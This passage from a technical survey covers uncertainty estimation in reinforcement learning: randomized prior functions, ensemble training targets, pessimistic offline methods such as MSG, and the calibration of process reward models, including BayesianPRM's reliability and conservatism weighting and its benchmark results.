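Uncertainty can also disappear on its way from one state to another. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a deterministic step from A to B, no reward and no discount. The value of A must be as uncertain as the value of B. Suppose the beliefs about A and B have means μ_A and μ_B and variances σ_A² and σ_B². Training the belief about A on squared error, with independent draws from both beliefs, minimises

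(μ_A − μ_B)² + σ_A² + σ_B²

The minimum is at σ_A = 0, so A's value appears certain no matter how uncertain B's value is. The draws need to be matched so that each hypothesis about B produces its own hypothesis about A.

An ensemble can do this by training each member on its own target. Suppose γ is again 0.9 and two members estimate B at 1 and 3, so the estimates have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

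| Target for A | Members' estimates of A | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's own | 0.9 and 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shared mean | 1.8 and 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Shared mean minus standard deviation | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both shared targets remove the disagreement at A. The pessimistic one still gives the right lower bound here, because its target already includes the penalty. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proves that this can fail, because lowering a network's target at one input can raise its prediction at another. Suppose the prediction at state C moves by −0.5 times any change in a target that contains the estimate for state D. A penalty of 1 at D lowers that target by 0.9 and raises the prediction at C by 0.45. If the members' remaining disagreement at C is 0.2, subtracting it leaves the "pessimistic" estimate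 0.25 above the unpenalised one. With independent targets, the algorithm subtracts a standard deviation only after training, and because a standard deviation cannot be negative, the penalty cannot raise the estimate.

The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, but the same formula holds for linear models. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small datasets with linear models, and in 221 of them the shared target produced a bonus for at least one state and action.

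Their algorithm, MSG, trains every Q-function on its own target and optimises the policy against the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The hardest tests were two large mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 networks, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. Ensembles with shared pessimistic targets failed completely on the maze tasks, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On simpler locomotion tasks, four networks did as well as 64.

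These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the tuning behind them still matters. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried multipliers of 4 and 8 and four strengths of a regulariser that favours actions in the dataset, and reported that the best combination varied by maze. If the spread were the standard deviation of a Gaussian posterior, the true value would fall more than four standard deviations below the mean only about once in 30,000 cases, so multipliers this large are hard to interpret as confidence levels. They more likely compensate for a spread that is too small, or for the policy's tendency to find actions whose values are overestimated. Either way, the pessimism coefficient is a hyperparameter set to a point estimate.

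### Random priors and their scale

Independent targets preserve disagreement only if the members disagree to begin with. If the agent has never seen a reward, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues therefore add a fixed random network to each member and train the rest of the member so that the sum fits the data. The random networks keep the members' predictions different where there are no data.

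If the model is linear, the measurement noise is Gaussian, and random noise is added to each member's training targets, the members are exact posterior samples. In the earlier anchored-ensemble example, the posterior variance was 0.1, but the anchors alone gave the trained weights a variance of only 0.01. Adding noise to the targets with the measurement's variance of 1/9 contributes the missing 0.9² × 1/9 = 0.09. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

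The 2018 experiments tested exploration. One task was a chain of N left-or-right choices in which only one of the 2^N sequences earned a positive total reward. Ensembles of 20 networks with random priors solved chains of up to 60 steps, and the time they needed grew roughly as N³. Ensembles without random priors failed on the longer chains. On a task that required swinging up and balancing a pole, only the version with random priors ever earned a positive total reward.

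Osband and colleagues multiplied the random network by a scale that serves as the prior's standard deviation. They varied this scale between runs but held it fixed within each one.

They also prove that duplicating every training example does not change dropout's spread. The spread therefore cannot shrink with more evidence the way a posterior's does. The dropout method in *RewardUQ* has the same limitation.

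### Value ensembles in 2026

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) tested how such ensembles behave away from the data. On a synthetic regression problem, the uncertainty of an ordinary ten-member ensemble collapsed between clusters of training points. Adding standard random networks as priors did not prevent this, because they were nearly linear across the range of the data. Random functions that approximate draws from a Gaussian process worked better as priors, and the ensemble's uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

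Under TD learning, the random prior also distorts the reward that the trainable part learns from. Suppose one member's prior is 2 at A and −1 at B, the reward is zero and γ = 0.9. The trainable part must then learn as if the step from A to B had a reward of 0.9 × (−1) − 2 = −2.9. This false reward differs across members and transitions, so it acts as noise in the targets. Diaz-Bone and colleagues split the model into three trainable parts. The first learns the mean value from the reward alone, the second cancels the prior on visited states, and the third carries the remaining uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones.

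To test this, they evaluated a fixed policy on the pole task and compared each state's predicted uncertainty with the actual error in its value. The split model's uncertainty correlated more closely with the error at every prior length-scale they tried, and it identified unfamiliar states better. But a correlation, like the ranking tests for reward models, does not show whether the uncertainty has the right scale. Their final exploration method also passes back the absolute value of each member's residual instead of the signed one. This improved exploration, but the result is no longer a distribution over value functions.

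The prior's length-scale has the same role as in an ordinary Gaussian process, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues suggest tuning it or setting it from knowledge of the task. Each member could have a different length-scale, but weighting the members by how well their length-scales explain the data would require a marginal likelihood, and bootstrapped targets do not provide a suitable one.

A related problem for offline methods is that the size of an ensemble's spread depends on the task, as *UNIQ* (2026) notes. *UNIQ* normalises the spread by conformal prediction before subtracting a multiple of it from the value. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the spread to construct a set of plausible values for the actions in each state, and optimises the policy against that set. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*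 (2026) treats the spread as coming from a posterior and uses it as a penalty. That interpretation is even less secure here than for ordinary ensembles, because the targets are bootstrapped.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores an unfinished solution by the chance that it will end in a correct answer. This chance is the solution's value when a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and there is no discount. Developers can estimate it without bootstrapping by sampling many completions and counting the successes. With N independent completions and a true chance of q, the count is binomial and the observed success rate has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/N), which is 0.125 for q = 0.5 and N = 16. The label noise is therefore known, unlike the noise in the regression examples where a wrong noise model ruined the posterior.

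The chance q depends on which policy completes the solution. In *Know What You Don't Know*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 23 percent of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics benchmark, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 80 percent. A process reward model given only the problem must assign both policies the same score before they start. Its average score over the benchmark is therefore off by at least 28 percentage points for one of them.

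The figures below are expected calibration errors for a leading open process reward model. "Adjusted" means the model was fine-tuned on completions from the policy in question. The fine-tuned version predicts several quantiles of the success rate, and its results here use the median. The AIME problems are harder and less like the training data.

| Policy | MATH500, original | MATH500, adjusted | AIME, original | AIME, adjusted |
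|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The original errors were mostly overestimates. The Llama model solves only 0.4 percent of AIME problems, so a forecast near zero for every problem would have about the same error as the adjusted 0.004.

When the score decides how many solutions to sample, overestimates lead to too few samples. Getting at least one correct solution with probability C takes about log(1 − C)/log(1 − q) samples, where q is the probability that a single sample is correct. For C = 0.99, that is 7 samples if q is 0.5 and 44 if q is 0.1. If the model's estimate is 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, seven samples succeed only 52 percent of the time. With the original scores, this rule cut the Llama model's budget on MATH500 from 64 samples to about one, and accuracy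 fell from 47.6 to 22.8 percent. With a cautious quantile from the adjusted model, the rule used 64 percent of the original budget and accuracy was 46.2 percent.

### BayesianPRM

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, from October 2026, divides the error in a score r into two parts:

r − q_test = (r − q_label) + (q_label − q_test)

Here q_label is the chance of success under the policy that produced the training labels, and q_test is the chance under the policy in use. BayesianPRM handles the two parts separately. It puts 20 small reward heads on a shared language model, each with a fixed random prior network of the kind Osband and colleagues introduced. The heads train on 80 percent of the data.

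A "belief network" then learns from the other 20 percent how much to trust each head on a given partial solution. For K successes in N completions, the ideal weight of head m, which predicts r_m, is proportional to

[r_m^K (1 − r_m)^(N−K)]^(1/β₁)

With β₁ = 1, this is Bayes' rule with equal prior weights. The experiments used β₁ = 0.05, which raises the likelihood to the power 20 and so treats 16 completions as if they were 320. Suppose two heads predict 0.5 and 0.6, and 10 of 16 completions succeed. Bayes' rule favours the second head by 1.6 to 1, but the sharpened rule favours it by about 16,000 to 1. SafeBayes does the opposite and raises the likelihood to a power below 1. New partial solutions have no completion counts, so the network must predict the weights from the text and the heads' scores, which should make the weights less extreme.

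These weights vary from one partial solution to the next, so the method is closer to stacking with weights that depend on the input. They are not the posterior probabilities of the heads given the whole dataset, which would probably concentrate on one head.

The conservative reweighting then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r_m/β₂), where β₂ is also 0.05. If two equally trusted heads predict 0.9 and 0.7, the lower one receives 98 percent of the weight and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula uses the same calculation for the adversary's choice of a worse reward distribution.

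The only evidence from inside the training distribution is plots for a standard process reward model. When the policy was the same one used to label the training data, the model's errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were much larger for a geometry dataset held out of training. With a weaker policy, the model overestimated success even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones.

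BayesianPRM was tested on four image-reasoning benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives expected calibration errors. BetaPRM, a rival method, predicts a Beta distribution for each chance of success but does not account for a change of policy.

| Model | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.321 | 0.287 | 0.148 | 0.270 | 0.257 |
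| BetaPRM | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.276 | 0.286 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.210 | 0.202 | 0.111 | 0.220 | 0.186 |
| BayesianPRM, belief network trained on the test policy's completions | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.135 | 0.126 |

BayesianPRM improved on the standard model in every case, but its average error of 0.186 is still large. Overestimates accounted for 85 percent of its squared error, even after the conservative reweighting.

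The comparison with plain averaging covers only best-of-16 sampling accuracy, not calibration. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the standard model reached 55.0 percent and plain averaging of the heads reached 55.4. Reliability weights alone gave 55.7, conservative weights alone 55.9, and both together 56.5. Results on single benchmarks typically varied by 0.5 to 1 point between training runs, so the small differences between these variants are hard to separate from noise.

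The scale of the random priors affected accuracy about as much as the whole weighting scheme did. Reducing the scale from 10 to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 56.5 to 55.2. The paper compared values of this scale, of β₁ and of β₂ on the same four benchmarks as the main results, then fixed one value of each. The values of β₁ ran from 0.001 to 0.1, so none of them corresponded to Bayes' rule.

### Why averaging is not enough here

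The conservative reweighting is included because averaging over the heads cannot solve the whole problem. Suppose a partial solution succeeds 80 percent of the time under the labelling policy but 50 percent under the weaker one that is in use. Given enough labels, an exact posterior would settle on 0.8, which is correct for the labelling policy but 30 points too high for the policy in use. Averaging over the prior scale as well would not correct this error, since every setting learns from the same labels.

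*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* describes the factor exp(−r_m/β₂) as a likelihood, but the factor expresses a prior expectation that scores will be too high, not the probability of any observation. Reweighting by this factor can lower a score only as far as the lowest head's prediction. If all 20 heads in the example predict 0.8, the reweighting has no effect and the error is as large as before. If the policy in use is stronger than the labelling policy, the reweighting moves the score in the wrong direction. The paper acknowledges that the correction works in only one direction and that the best β₂ varies between datasets and policies.

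A more direct way to address the change of policy is to train on newly labelled completions from the test policy. Doing this with the belief network reduced the average calibration error from 0.186 to 0.126. Temperature scaling of a standard model on the same completions left an average error of 0.290, perhaps because the completions were for problems from the training collection rather than the benchmarks.

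All these calibration errors were measured on partial solutions drawn at random from the policy's ordinary responses. Best-of-16 sampling keeps the response that the model scores highest out of 16. The paper reports how often those selected responses were correct, but not whether their scores were calibrated.
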